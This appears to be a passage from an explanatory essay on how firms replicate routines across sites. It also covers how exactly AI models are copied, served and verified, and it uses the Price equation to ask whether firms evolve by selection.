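| Long | To order | Counter | $300 |
| Long | To order | Table | $700 |

The original restaurant uses the first combination. A copy that gets one of the three decisions wrong earns $450 to $600, only about half the original's profit. But its manager can recover by trying one change at a time and keeping the best, because correcting the error raises profit more than any other single change.

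A copy with two wrong decisions fares worse. Suppose it has the short menu but cooks to order and serves at tables, for a profit of $550 a day. Cooking ahead would raise profit to $600 and a longer menu would raise it to $700, so the manager lengthens the menu, the one decision the copy had right. Changing any one decision from there lowers profit, so the manager stops at $700 with all three decisions different from the original's. The other copies with two errors end up with the same three decisions.

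None of this would happen if each decision added a fixed amount to profit. Correcting any error would then help, and a manager could correct errors in any order.

### Landscapes with many peaks

Rivkin (2000), in *Imitation of Complex Strategies*, studied this problem with a model that can have many more decisions. It comes from a family of models that management scholars borrowed from evolutionary biology, and Csaszar and Siggelkow (2010), in *How Much to Copy?*, explain how they work. A firm makes N yes-or-no decisions. Each one contributes to performance, and the size of its contribution depends on that decision and on K others. A computer draws every possible contribution at random between 0 and 1, and the firm's performance is the average:

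P = (c₁ + c₂ + … + c_N) / N

We can picture each combination of decisions as a place on a landscape, with its performance as the height. A peak is a combination that no single change would improve. The restaurant has two peaks. When K is 0, there is only one peak, and a firm can reach it by improving one decision at a time.

When K is as large as possible, each combination's performance is in effect an independent random draw. With 12 decisions there are 4,096 combinations, and each has 12 neighbours that differ from it in one decision. A combination has a 1 in 13 chance of beating all its neighbours, so there are about 315 peaks on average, and most of them are well below the highest.

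A small copying error can then do a lot of harm. With K at 0, one wrong decision changes one of the 12 contributions. With K at 11, it changes all of them, and the copy starts out no better on average than a firm that made every decision at random. If it then tries to improve step by step, it will probably get stuck on some other peak. Rivkin held copying accuracy fixed at less than perfect and found that errors did more and more harm as complexity increased. His model leaves out the usual resource-based explanations for why rivals can't catch up, so the result comes from complexity alone.

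The random contributions are the least realistic part. In a real restaurant, new napkins don't change the value of everything else. The average Mail Boxes Etc. licensee followed about half the plan and still built a network, which would be very surprising if nearly every step depended on every other. Lucas, at the University of Zurich, notes that researchers strongly agree that accurate replication is hard or even impossible, but agree much less on whether inaccurate copies perform worse.

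### Why owners gain most at moderate complexity

A firm that copies its own routine can consult the original, while an outside imitator has to guess at more of it. Rivkin found in *Replication Without Imitation at Moderate Complexity* (2001) that the firm's advantage over imitators is greatest when its strategy is moderately complex.

The formula for the share of steps that still work gives a rough idea of why. Suppose the owner copies each decision correctly 95 per cent of the time, and an outsider 80 per cent of the time:

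| K | Works in owner's copy | Works in outsider's copy | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 80% | 15 |
| 2 | 86% | 51% | 35 |
| 8 | 63% | 13% | 50 |
| 20 | 34% | 1% | 33 |
| 50 | 7% | 0% | 7 |

This covers only the moment of copying. In Rivkin's model, firms then keep improving one decision at a time. When decisions don't interact, this removes the gap at the top of the table, because the owner and the outsider both climb to the same single peak. When the strategy is very intricate, both fail, because even the owner's few errors leave the copy far from the original. At intermediate levels of interaction, the owner's copy often lands close enough to climb back to the original's peak, but the outsider's doesn't.

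Where the middle lies depends on how much better informed the owner is. In the invented example, the gap is widest when each decision depends on seven or eight others. If the owner copied 99 per cent of decisions correctly, the gap would be widest when each decision depends on 13 or 14 others.

"Loosely coupled" organisations, whose parts depend on one another only to some extent, often compete well. Rivkin suggests that this may be partly because they can copy themselves and their rivals can't copy them. Scholars had usually credited other causes.

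### An exact copy is easier to diagnose

Szulanski told INSEAD Knowledge about a German chemical company that opened a plant in Thailand and copied its processes exactly. The plant still had problems, but because the processes matched, the company quickly traced the trouble to the water, which was different from the water in Germany.

If the company had also changed ten things in advance to suit Thailand, any of the ten could have caused the problem. If practices interact, any combination of the changes could have caused it, and ten changes make 1,023 possible combinations. Having few differences to check helped Intel's engineers find a mistyped recipe within a week.

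Szulanski thinks a site will eventually have to adapt, because every environment is different. He argues for copying first mainly because a firm that adapts in advance can't interpret its results. If they are poor, either the changes were wrong or the staff carried them out badly, and comparing the site with the original won't show which.

The anecdote about the Thai plant comes from someone who advocates exact copying. It is good evidence that exact copying makes faults easier to find, but not that exact copies have fewer faults, since this one did not work until the company dealt with the water. Testing the local water before opening might have found the problem even faster.

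Szulanski also cites Starbucks, which began in Seattle by copying an Italian coffee bar, down to the opera music and the lack of seats or skimmed milk. The company then dropped what made no sense to Americans. Starbucks was an outsider imitating what it could see, so the example illustrates copying first and adapting later better than it illustrates a firm replicating its own routines. It also leaves out any coffee bars that copied just as closely and went bankrupt.

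Jensen and Szulanski found more systematic evidence that adapting a practice makes it harder to move across borders. They had expected the opposite, since the standard advice was that a practice needs more adaptation when the two countries' institutions differ more. Earlier arguments had mostly been about how well a foreign subsidiary does in the long run, but Jensen and Szulanski pointed out that a practice has to be transferred successfully before its long-run fit matters.

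The study of 122 transfers used structural equation modelling, which estimates relationships between things that researchers can't observe directly, such as difficulty, from several survey answers about each. The method doesn't show whether adaptation or difficulty came first. A recipient that can't get a practice to work has a reason to change it, so difficulty may have led to adaptation in some of the transfers. Even when adaptation makes a transfer harder, it may leave the site with a practice that suits it better.

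### When the original is the wrong thing to copy

Copying first is a weaker strategy when a completely different combination of practices works best in the new place. Suppose the lunch restaurant opens a branch in a district where customers want long business lunches. Counter service with a short menu earns $800 there, and table service with a long menu of dishes cooked to order earns $1,200. The mixed combinations still earn $600 or less.

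An exact copy would earn $800, and changing any one decision alone would reduce that. A cautious manager who adapted one decision at a time would conclude that the original was right. To earn $1,200, the branch has to change all three decisions together, which amounts to designing a new restaurant. *Redesigning Routines for Replication* (Gupta, Hoopes and Knott, 2014) considers such cases and discusses the view that in a completely new context a firm has to redesign a routine, and can neither rely on one that evolved elsewhere nor copy its latest version exactly.

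The original may also contain mistakes. Szulanski says firms often copy features that turn out to be unnecessary or even comical. Intel reproduced a door that led to another building in the original factory but led nowhere in the new one. The door presumably did little harm, but a firm that can't tell which features matter can't tell which are harmful either, and exact copying spreads the harmful ones along with the harmless ones.

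A site can also look excellent for a while because it was lucky, and copying its practices won't reproduce that luck. Szulanski therefore advises firms to validate a practice before copying it.

### What uniformity costs

Even a chain with an excellent template can miss improvements by making every outlet follow it, because no outlet tries anything else. Suppose, for example, that each of 100 outlets tries its own change, and each change has a 2 per cent chance of being a real improvement. The chance that at least one outlet finds an improvement is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87 per cent. If only one pilot outlet tries a change, the chance is 2 per cent.

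The chain also ends up with about 98 changes that do nothing or do harm. It then has to recognise the improvement and get the other outlets to adopt it, which may be the harder part. Sorenson and Sørensen (2001), in *Finding the right mix*, found evidence of this trade-off among American restaurant chains. Franchised outlets gave a chain better opportunities to learn by experiment, because their owners have different incentives from salaried managers. Chains could more easily spread what they had learned and enforce standards in outlets they owned. The mix of franchised and chain-owned outlets affected how well a chain performed.

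So a chain whose outlets all experiment might discover a lot but use little of it, while one whose outlets all follow instructions could spread discoveries quickly but would have few to spread. A chain could also run its experiments centrally, as Intel did in its development plants, so the findings don't imply that every chain should have both kinds of outlet.

Uniformity also makes experiments more informative. If one of 100 nearly identical outlets changes its menu, the other 99 show what would probably have happened without the change. If all 100 differ in dozens of ways, it is much harder to know why one of them did well. A firm probably learns most when most sites follow a standard closely and a few depart from it on purpose.

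*The Replication Dilemma Unravelled* (D'Adderio, 2014) studies an electronics firm that was under pressure both to copy a routine exactly and to innovate during the same transfer. The people doing the work can't fully satisfy both demands. An engineer who finds a better method halfway through a transfer has to either hold it back or use it and spoil the comparison with the original.

### Principles instead of a template

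A firm can also pass on the reasons behind a practice and let each site work out the details. In the two organisations that Baden-Fuller and Winter studied, copying by principles could be as fast and cheap as copying from a template, with results of comparable quality. Two cases are too few to tell how often this happens.

Kandora (2018) quotes a test that counts copying as successful when "broadly equivalent outcomes are realized by similar means". A branch could pass this test while differing from the original in hundreds of details. That seems reasonable for a consulting office but risky for a chip factory, where no one knows in advance which details are harmless.

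Principles help only if someone knows them and the recipient has the absorptive capacity to turn them into specific actions. The principle "keep the oil hot enough" doesn't help a cook who doesn't know how hot that is.

The 237 consulting projects studied by Oldroyd and colleagues fit this. More experienced managers used principles more, while people working at a greater institutional distance, where laws and customs differed more, used templates more. The second finding is a bit surprising, since distance is usually the argument for adapting. People in unfamiliar settings may know less about what they can safely change. The first finding complicates the finding that principles made projects more responsive to customers, because experienced managers would probably have been more responsive anyway.

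Most firms use something in between. *Putting strategy into action* (Friesl, Larty and Jacobs) describes a franchise with 56 outlets whose chief executive wrote "Ten Commandments" for selling. A sales manual breaks each commandment into checklists and flow charts. But each outlet has to interpret the manual for its own region, so even a franchisee who wants to follow it exactly has to make decisions it doesn't cover.

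*The replication of expansive production knowledge*, which followed two offshore transfers of production lines over two years, likewise argues against treating templates and principles as alternatives. A site might copy a working line and learn the principles as it goes, so that when it needs to change something, it would know more about what the change will affect.

### How much to copy

Csaszar and Siggelkow ran simulations to find out how much a firm should copy under different conditions. Each simulation had five firms, and each firm made 12 decisions. A firm improved one decision at a time until it got stuck, then copied a fixed number of practices from the best performer and began improving again. They averaged 1,000 runs for each setting and measured performance after 10 rounds and after 100.

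In some runs the firms were similar, so the same practices worked equally well for all of them. In others the firms shared only four of the 12 contributions to performance.

| Situation | Best number to copy, after 10 rounds | Best number to copy, after 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Similar firms, few interactions | As many as possible | About 5 |
| Similar firms, many interactions | 10 | An intermediate number |
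| Dissimilar firms | 0 | 1 to 3 |

When similar firms had many interactions among their practices, copying three practices was worse in the short run than copying none. The new practices clashed with the old ones, and there were too many of them to undo easily. Firms that pick a few "best practices" from their top site and add them to another site's existing routine risk the same problem. Copying ten practices worked well because they mostly depended on one another.

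In the long run, copying a moderate number of practices did best because it moved a firm off its current peak without tying it to the leader's, so the firm explored more combinations. Even an unsuitable practice can help in this way. Csaszar and Siggelkow speculate that airport business books sell for this reason, since a little mediocre advice may get a firm searching again. Firms dissimilar to the leader gained from a little copying only when they didn't know which practices they shared with it. Those that copied only the shared practices kept copying the same few, and would have done best by copying nothing.

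Practices with few links to the rest of the organisation are an exception. The US agency that flies prisoners around the country has little in common with American Airlines, but it could probably copy the airline's engine maintenance.

The simulated firms already had practices, and trying a new combination took them only time. A new site has no old routine to clash with the copy, and undoing a mistake there can be expensive. Both differences favour copying more at the start than the long-run column suggests. *Replication using templates* adds that when a chain's units or their surroundings are similar, choosing a few high-performing templates matters more than choosing many.

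A new site should usually begin with a close copy if the original has worked for some time, nobody can fully explain why, and the two places are alike. The case for copying is stronger when results are needed soon and people can still visit the original. Early changes to the routine make more sense when people at the new site know of a specific difference, such as a local law or the mineral content of the water, and understand what it affects. Changes are also safer in a self-contained part of the routine, or when the people making them have enough experience to know the reasons behind the original. If the new market is so different that the original would be a poor design for it, the firm will spend money on a faithful copy and mainly learn that the design doesn't fit.

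## How exactly can an AI model be copied?

Intel needed audits, committees and matching water pipes to keep its factories alike. Copying an AI model is much easier, at least at first, because its weights are numbers in a file. Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, has about a trillion weights, according to *Born To Be Agentic*, and other companies quickly began running their own copies. If each weight takes up one byte, the file is a terabyte, or 8,000 gigabits. A link that carries 10 gigabits a second moves it in about 13 minutes:

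8,000 gigabits / 10 gigabits per second = 800 seconds

Each site that has the file can pass it on, so the number of copies could double every 13 minutes. At that rate, a model that starts at one site could be at 128 sites in about an hour and a half.

The recipient can confirm the copy with a checksum, a short code that a computer calculates from the whole file. Changing even one bit changes the code, so if the copy's code matches the original's, the files are almost certainly identical. If it doesn't, the recipient downloads the file again. Even a careful franchisee would probably get some of a plan's 335 steps wrong, but a computer routinely gets 8 trillion bits right because it can detect and correct its errors. Causal ambiguity, one of the largest barriers in Szulanski's survey, doesn't make the copy less accurate.

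Training a person takes much longer than copying a trained model. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) found that new customer-support agents at a large American software company solved about 1.8 customer problems an hour and took eight to ten months to reach 2.5. Industry estimates suggest that 60 per cent of such agents leave each year, at a cost of $10,000 to $20,000 each in the United States, so firms keep paying for the same training. A model's skills are stored in a file, so they aren't lost through staff turnover or lack of practice.

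### Same weights, different answers

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software running it usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. Two identical copies can therefore answer the same question differently, and so can a single copy asked twice. A setting called temperature controls this randomness, and when it is zero, the software always picks the most probable token.

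We might expect identical copies to agree word for word at temperature zero, but they often don't. Computers keep only a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gives an extreme example:

(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0

0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1

A server handles requests from many users in batches, and the size of a batch can change the order in which the server's chips add numbers. Batch sizes vary with demand, so the answer to one person's question can depend on how many other people are using the service.

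Another common explanation is that the parts of a chip finish their work in an unpredictable order. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) points to the scheduling of parallel calculations, for example. Thinking Machines argues against this, because repeating one multiplication 1,000 times on the same chip gave the same result every time, while changing the batch size changed the result. This matters because engineers can make chips add in the same order whatever the batch size, though the calculations then run more slowly. In LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), one serving program produced up to 18 different outputs per set of 50 trials in its normal mode, but only one in its deterministic mode.

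A tiny rounding difference can change which token a model picks when two are almost equally likely. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, one run gave "know" a probability of 49.75 per cent and "have" 43.91 per cent. In another run, "have" was ahead, at 46.65 per cent to 46.64. Once two runs pick different tokens, the rest of their answers can be completely different.

They tested four small models at temperature zero on 12 set-ups, which differed in the type of chip, the number of chips and the batch size. With a common 16-bit number format, one model's score on a set of 30 competition maths problems had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the set-ups, and the length of its answers had a standard deviation of about 9,000 tokens. With 32-bit numbers, both standard deviations fell to zero. The 9-point figure is larger than the typical effect, partly because each of the 30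 problems is worth more than 3 points. On a set of 500 problems, the same model's score varied by only about 1 point.

Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) found in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* that a model's output can also differ between two 16-bit formats on the same hardware. Recalculating the last step in 32 bits whenever the top two tokens had close scores raised the rate of exact matches by 22 to 36 percentage points on one type of chip. But the benefit disappeared for batches of eight or more requests.

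A rounding error can presumably lead a model to the right answer as easily as the wrong one, so these differences don't mean that one copy is better than another. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) cites evidence that accuracy can vary by double-digit percentages between repeated runs at temperature zero, but argues that variation is valuable and that engineers shouldn't try to eliminate it. A fair test compares the copy's whole range of answers with the original's.

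### Is a service running the model it names?

Most customers send questions to a company that runs the model and never see the weights, so they can't calculate a checksum. The company may have stored the weights with fewer digits to save money (quantization). It may also have fine-tuned the model or set it up incorrectly.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, designed a test that needs only the answers. It collects several answers to each prompt from the service and from the official weights. For each pair of answers to the same prompt, it counts the positions where both have the same character, and then combines the averages:

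distance = W₁ + W₂ − 2B

W₁ is the average match between two answers from the official weights, W₂ is the average match between two answers from the service, and B is the average match between one of each. If the service runs the official weights, all three should be about equal, so the distance should be close to zero. Suppose W₁ is 12, W₂ is 16 and B is 11. The distance is 12 + 16 − 2 × 11 = 6. The researchers can find out how often chance would produce a distance that large by repeatedly shuffling the answers between the two groups.

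They tested 31 services from nine companies in the summer of 2024, each offering one of four Llama models from Meta. Eleven services gave detectably different answers from both the full-precision and the 16-bit versions of Meta's weights. The threshold was strict enough that chance would probably account for no more than one of the 11. Perplexity's services failed every test, while those from Azure, Deepinfra and Together passed every test. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together. For one Llama model, the answers from Perplexity's version differed from those of Meta's weights about as much as the answers from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo did.

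The test detects a difference but does not show its cause or whether it does harm. On coding problems, larger distances tended to go with larger gaps in accuracy, but the relationship explained only 39 per cent of the variation. A service can also pass with slightly altered weights, because ten answers per prompt are too few to reveal every small change.

*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied the same test to unofficial resellers. One reseller's versions of GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 were distinguishable from the official ones on both maths and science questions, so its customers might be paying for a different model.

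### Running the right file wrongly

A company can have an exact copy of a model's file and still run it incorrectly. After Moonshot released a model called K2 Thinking, users reported strange test scores. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* attributes many of these to incorrect settings, including temperature. Moonshot made its own service enforce the right settings, but then found widespread differences between that service and other companies' services running the model. It now publishes tests that let those companies compare their results with its own.

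Moonshot's service is therefore a template for the other hosts. Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* compares tool calls, which are requests the model sends to another program, such as a search. In November 2025, every tool call from the version run by the company Fireworks was in the correct format, but that version made only 1,703 calls, compared with 1,958 and 1,984 for Moonshot's own two versions. The shortfall is about ten times the gap between Moonshot's versions, so it is probably not due to chance, though some requests may have failed.

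vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes a more specific problem with Kimi K2's tool calls in a popular serving program. It recommends versions of the model with an updated chat template, which arranges a conversation in the format the model expects. The update changes a few lines of text and leaves the weights alone.

Moonshot's slogan is "Weights are open. The knowledge to run them correctly must be too." A host without that knowledge lacks absorptive capacity, although most of what it needs to know is easy to write down. Moonshot has a commercial reason to find fault with other hosts, but it has published most of its tests, so those hosts can check its claims. Running the full set of tests took about 15 hours on two eight-chip servers, nearly 70 times as long as moving a terabyte over a 10-gigabit link.

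Developers can also have trouble running their own models. Anthropic runs its Claude models on three kinds of chips, and the models gave worse answers in August and early September 2025. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* attributes the decline entirely to faults in the systems around the models. One fault sent some requests to servers set up for much longer conversations. It affected 0.8 per cent of requests to one model at first, but 16 per cent in the worst hour, after a routine change to how the servers shared work. Another fault occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions.

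The third fault is the kind of problem Intel tried to prevent by banning compensating adjustments. In December 2024 engineers noticed that the most probable token sometimes disappeared from consideration, so they added a workaround. In August 2025 they removed it because they thought they had fixed the cause, and this exposed a deeper fault that the workaround had been hiding.

Anthropic took weeks to resolve this. Its tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. The faults also had different symptoms on different platforms. Having exact copies of the weights at least narrows the search in cases like this, because engineers can rule out differences in the weights.

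Companies also give models standing instructions, tools and sometimes notes from earlier conversations. If two hotels ran identical weights, but one told the model to give refunds freely and the other told it to refuse them, their guests would get very different service. A company can copy these instructions and notes exactly too. But an instruction to check a particular booking system is useless in a hotel that uses a different one, and notes about one hotel's regular guests could mislead the model at another.

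### Fine-tuned and distilled descendants

Fine-tuning starts with an exact copy of the weights and then changes them. Even a small change gives the new file a different checksum, so a checksum can't show how much of the original's behaviour the fine-tuned model has kept. Comparing the two models' answers is more useful. Gao and colleagues lightly fine-tuned a small Llama model on 1,000 examples, and after only 42 training steps their test could usually distinguish it from the original. This was true even when they trained the model on computer code and tested it on paragraphs from Wikipedia. A firm that fine-tunes a model for one task may therefore change how it does others, although a change can be easy to detect and still be too small to matter.

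Many companies build products from other companies' models. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) describes prominent American developers basing products on Chinese open models, even as American firms accused Chinese rivals of copying their models.

Those accusations concern distillation, which doesn't require the original weights. A "teacher" model answers questions, and developers train a "student" model on the answers. A firm can distil its own model to get a smaller one that is cheaper to run. Distillation by an outsider is more like imitation, because the outsider sees the teacher's answers but not its weights. The outsider is still much better placed than a rival who can only taste McDonald's fries, because the outsider can choose the questions and ask thousands of them.

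AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. In one project from 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and used another OpenAI model to translate them. They turned these into 10,750 examples and trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further on them. The resulting model's weights came from Alibaba's model, and some of its new behaviour came from OpenAI's. According to AsiaOne, this kind of training, called distillation, can't reproduce everything a leading model can do, but it can preserve selected skills in a smaller one.

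In September 2026, American authorities publicly accused Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Distillation is not illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' output to train competitors. At a meeting in July, American officials had warned that some distillation could amount to intellectual property theft. Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against theft, but made no concrete commitments.

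The two sides also disagree about how much distillation matters. An American official said the American government considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was only one factor, alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The documents show that distillation is widespread in China, but not how much it has narrowed the gap. Comparing otherwise identical models trained with and without answers from American models would provide better evidence.

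### Does a copied model carry a routine?

A routine involves several people and their equipment, so a model that has learned one person's skill has learned only part of the routine. The best evidence of that part's usefulness comes from customer support.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied a software company whose customer support agents, most of them in the Philippines, answered technical questions from small American businesses. From 2020, some agents got an AI assistant that suggested replies, which they could use, edit or ignore. Its developers had fine-tuned a version of GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, on past customer chats, giving extra weight to those of the best agents. This was an attempt to copy good agents' tacit knowledge, such as when to ask another question and how to calm an angry customer. The developers could train the model on examples of this knowledge without anyone having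 to explain it.

The data covered 3 million chats by 5,172 agents, of whom 1,636 got the assistant. They got it at different times, so the researchers could compare the change in each agent's work with the work of colleagues who didn't have it yet. Before they got it, the 1,636 agents solved an average of 1.97 problems an hour.

| Agents | Change in problems solved per hour |
|---|---|
| All | +0.30 (15%) |
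| Least skilled fifth | +0.5 (36%) |
| Most skilled fifth | No significant change |
| Less than a month in the job | +0.7 |
| More than a year in the job | No effect |

New agents with the assistant took two months to reach 2.5 problems solved an hour, instead of eight to ten months. The most skilled agents solved a slightly smaller share of their customers' problems when they had the assistant, and their customers were slightly less satisfied.

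We would expect this if the assistant spread the best agents' practices, since those agents had little to learn from their own methods. The least skilled agents also began to write more like the most skilled ones. The similarity between the two groups' messages rose from 0.55 to 0.61, on a scale where 1 means identical in meaning.

Agents seem to have learned some practices from the assistant that they could use without it. During technical failures, agents who had used it for a few months still finished chats faster than they had before they got it. The improvement was clear among those who had followed its suggestions closely, but not among those who had often ignored them. Failures were rare, so these estimates are imprecise.

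The assistant may also have helped for reasons unrelated to the best agents' methods. It improved agents' English and gave them links to the company's technical documents, both of which would probably help beginners more than veterans. To isolate the effect of those methods, the company would have needed a second assistant trained without the best agents' chats. Managers also chose who got access first, although a small randomized pilot found similar gains in productivity.

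Like other agents, the best agents followed the assistant's suggestions more often over time, even though they gained little from doing so. Later versions of the assistant could therefore learn partly from replies that earlier versions had suggested, and from fewer that agents wrote themselves. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no decline in the assistant's usefulness during their study, but they warn that it could become worse at solving new problems.

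A larger randomized experiment at Alibaba found smaller benefits. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) followed 5,940 support agents with less than a year's experience, about half of whom got an AI assistant for four weeks in early 2024. The agents with the assistant identified customers' problems 7.9 per cent faster, and their ratings rose by 0.04 on a five-point scale. But their customers were about as likely as before to come back with the same problem within three days.

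The previously top-rated agents did worse with the assistant. Their ratings fell, and more of their customers came back. Alibaba's agents handle several chats at once, and the top agents stayed away from each chat for longer when they used the assistant, which seems to have disrupted how they divided their attention. Agents given the same assistant also worked quite differently, with about 18 per cent never using it and 6 per cent using it in every chat.

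At both companies, agents worked individually, and one agent's performance didn't directly affect another's. Most customer support is a conversation between one agent and one customer, which makes it particularly easy to copy. Work that depends on coordination, like directing Nelson and Winter's crane, is harder to copy. A model that can make a chip in one factory could still fail in another where the machines are different or the staff don't know what to expect from it.

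The American company's employees also had to learn to use the assistant, even though agents there worked alone. Each agent first attended a three-hour online session. Only two people ran the sessions, both alongside other full-time duties, and the budget limited how many agents could have access. In an average team, 5 per cent of agents had the assistant in October 2020 and 70 per cent had it by January 2021. This was fast for a new practice but far slower than copying the model.

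*Making Generative AI Workable at Work* (2026), which looks at small businesses in Kenya and Nigeria, notes that AI output is easy to reuse, but it is often unclear whether the output is correct or fits the job. Workers also have to sort out who is accountable for it.

The more of a routine's jobs a company gives to AI models, the more of the coordination between those jobs it can also copy, because the instructions, shared notes and software connecting the models are all files. The customers, building, local laws and any remaining human staff will still differ at each site.

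## Do firms evolve by selection if they copy themselves poorly?

Firms usually lose something when they copy a routine to a new site, which may help explain why bad firms last so long alongside good ones. Syverson (2010) reports in *What Determines Productivity?* that in the average American manufacturing industry, a plant at the 90th percentile of productivity makes 1.92 times as much from the same measured inputs as a plant at the 10th percentile. The industries are as narrow as saw blade manufacturing. Other economists have found average ratios above 5 in China and India. If the best plants could copy themselves well, we might expect them to take over their industries and close the gap.

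In the United States, the gap has, if anything, widened. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *A Joint Project* (2024) compares plants at the 75th and 25th percentiles, a narrower range than Syverson's. In the average industry, their productivity ratio rose from about 1.59 in 1987 to 1.70 in 2021. When larger plants were given more weight, it rose only from 1.58 to 1.63, so small plants probably account for much of the change.

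Some of this gap, like the gaps between plants of one firm, has nothing to do with routines. Economists calculate productivity as the output that measured inputs don't explain, and Syverson calls it in some ways "a measure of our ignorance". But he also finds that more productive plants are more likely to survive in almost every country, period and industry that economists have studied. So selection does occur, and the puzzle is why it doesn't have a larger effect. The best firms may be unable to pass on what makes them good, or their success may bring them too little growth.

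### Selection and copying in one equation

The Price equation, which George Price published in 1970, separates these two explanations. Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, derives a version that we can write as:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w × Δz) / w̄

Here z is a firm's score on some trait, such as productivity, and z̄ is the average score, so Δz̄ is the change in the average from one generation to the next. A firm leaves w successors, and w̄ is the average of w. For each firm, Δz is the average score of its successors minus its own score. E means the average over all the original firms.

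Cov(w, z) is the covariance of successors and scores. To calculate it, we multiply each firm's difference from the average score by its difference from the average number of successors, then average the products. It is positive if firms with high scores leave more successors. The covariance term is the effect of selection, and the term with Δz is the effect of imperfect copying.

Suppose half the firms in an industry score 10 and leave 0.8 successors each, while the other half score 12 and leave 1.2. The average score is 11 and the average number of successors is 1. The covariance is:

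½ × (−1) × (−0.2) + ½ × 1 × 0.2 = 0.2

If every successor scores the same as its parent, Δz is zero and the average rises from 11 to 11.2.

Now suppose that successors keep only a quarter of their parent's difference from 11. The successors of the weaker firms score 10.75, a gain of 0.75, and those of the stronger firms score 11.25, a loss of 0.75. The stronger firms have more successors, so the losses outweigh the gains:

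½ × 0.8 × 0.75 + ½ × 1.2 × (−0.75) = −0.15

The average therefore rises by only 0.2 − 0.15 = 0.05, to 11.05. In general, if successors keep a share h of their parent's difference from the average, then:

Δz̄ = h × Cov(w, z) / w̄

This share is the heritability. With h at a quarter, three-quarters of what selection achieved is lost in copying.

Weak selection can have the same result. If copying is perfect but the stronger firms leave 1.05 successors and the weaker ones 0.95, the covariance is 0.05 and the average again rises to 11.05. We therefore can't infer from slow improvement in an industry whether poor copying or weak selection is the cause.

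The equation is always true because it only rearranges the definition of the change in the average, so its critics dismiss it as a tautology. Frank accepts the word, which he had used himself, but thinks the rearrangement is valuable because it separates selection from everything else. He also accepts that the equation can't predict what happens over many generations without further assumptions.

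### How quickly an advantage fades

Suppose selection operates for one round and then stops, and each generation keeps half of its parents' difference from 11. With perfect copying, selection would have added 0.2. Instead, the first generation of successors keeps a gain of 0.1, the second 0.05, the third 0.025 and the fourth 0.0125, which is about 6 per cent of the original advantage.

If selection instead continues at the same strength, each round adds another 0.2 before copying removes part of the total. The average then approaches a ceiling, where the two effects cancel out:

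highest possible gain = 0.2 × h / (1 − h)

| Heritability (h) | Share of one round's advantage left in the fourth generation | Most that repeated selection can add to the average |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.4% | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | 6% | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 66% | 1.8 |
| 0.99 | 96% | 19.8 |
| 1 | 100% | No limit |

When heritability (h) is 0.5, endless rounds of selection achieve no more than one round with perfect copying. Raising h from 0.9 to 0.99 makes the limit on what selection can achieve 11 times higher. Reaching these higher limits would also require new differences between firms to keep appearing, because selection has no effect once all firms are alike.

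These figures assume that every round of copying loses the same share of the remaining advantage, which may be too pessimistic. Suppose half of a firm's advantage comes from a good routine and half from luck, such as a fire at a rival's factory. Its successors would inherit only the half that came from the routine, but they might pass that half on in full. A heritability of one half between parents and their immediate successors could therefore mean that the advantage soon disappears or that part of it lasts. Researchers need data on later generations to tell which.

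### Why firms may be selected but barely evolve

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* (2007) uses the Price equation to argue that competition among firms that sometimes spin off new ones isn't enough to produce complex adaptations. Much of a corporation's character comes from its leaders, and a spin-off can't copy them. If the firms descended from a company don't much resemble it after four generations, selection can build on the results of at most about four generations, because earlier results have been lost.

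He contrasts this with DNA, which a cell copies with about one error per 100 million letters. In his example, a gene that gives a 3 per cent advantage takes 768 generations to spread through a population, and only then can another gene that depends on it spread. For half of an advantage to survive that long, each generation would have to keep 99.9 per cent of it. He estimates that corporations have had ten generations at most, which would be too few even if they copied themselves perfectly.

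Yudkowsky accepts that bad firms go bankrupt. He compares them to stars that explode early, which are also less likely to be in the sky tonight. But a star that burns for a long time doesn't pass on whatever made it last, so astronomers shouldn't expect to find intricate structures that help stars burn longer.

Yudkowsky also argues that bankruptcy provides too little information to design a firm. If half of all firms failed in each round, surviving a round would settle one yes-or-no question about a firm's design. Ten rounds could pick out the best of about 1,000 designs, but a firm that makes just 100 yes-or-no decisions has about 10³⁰ possible designs. He concludes that people design most of a corporation's complex features and that selection adds only a little.

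Gwern Branwen reaches a similar conclusion in *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, starting from the puzzle of unequal productivity. He writes that "the striking thing about corporations improving is that they don't". He argues that corporations vary and undergo selection but can't replicate themselves. A division spun off from a large company may have none of what made its parent successful. An acquired company keeps its own character, as the survey of American plants also suggested. If corporations could clone themselves, Branwen would expect the descendants of one extremely efficient company to have taken over whole industries by now.

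He adds that companies can't even stay the same over time, and usually become sluggish with age. He thinks that, apart from new technology, the average corporation is little more efficient than one from 50 years ago. But a company often has to change its routines to use a new technology, so it's hard to say how much of the gain comes from the technology and how much from the routines.

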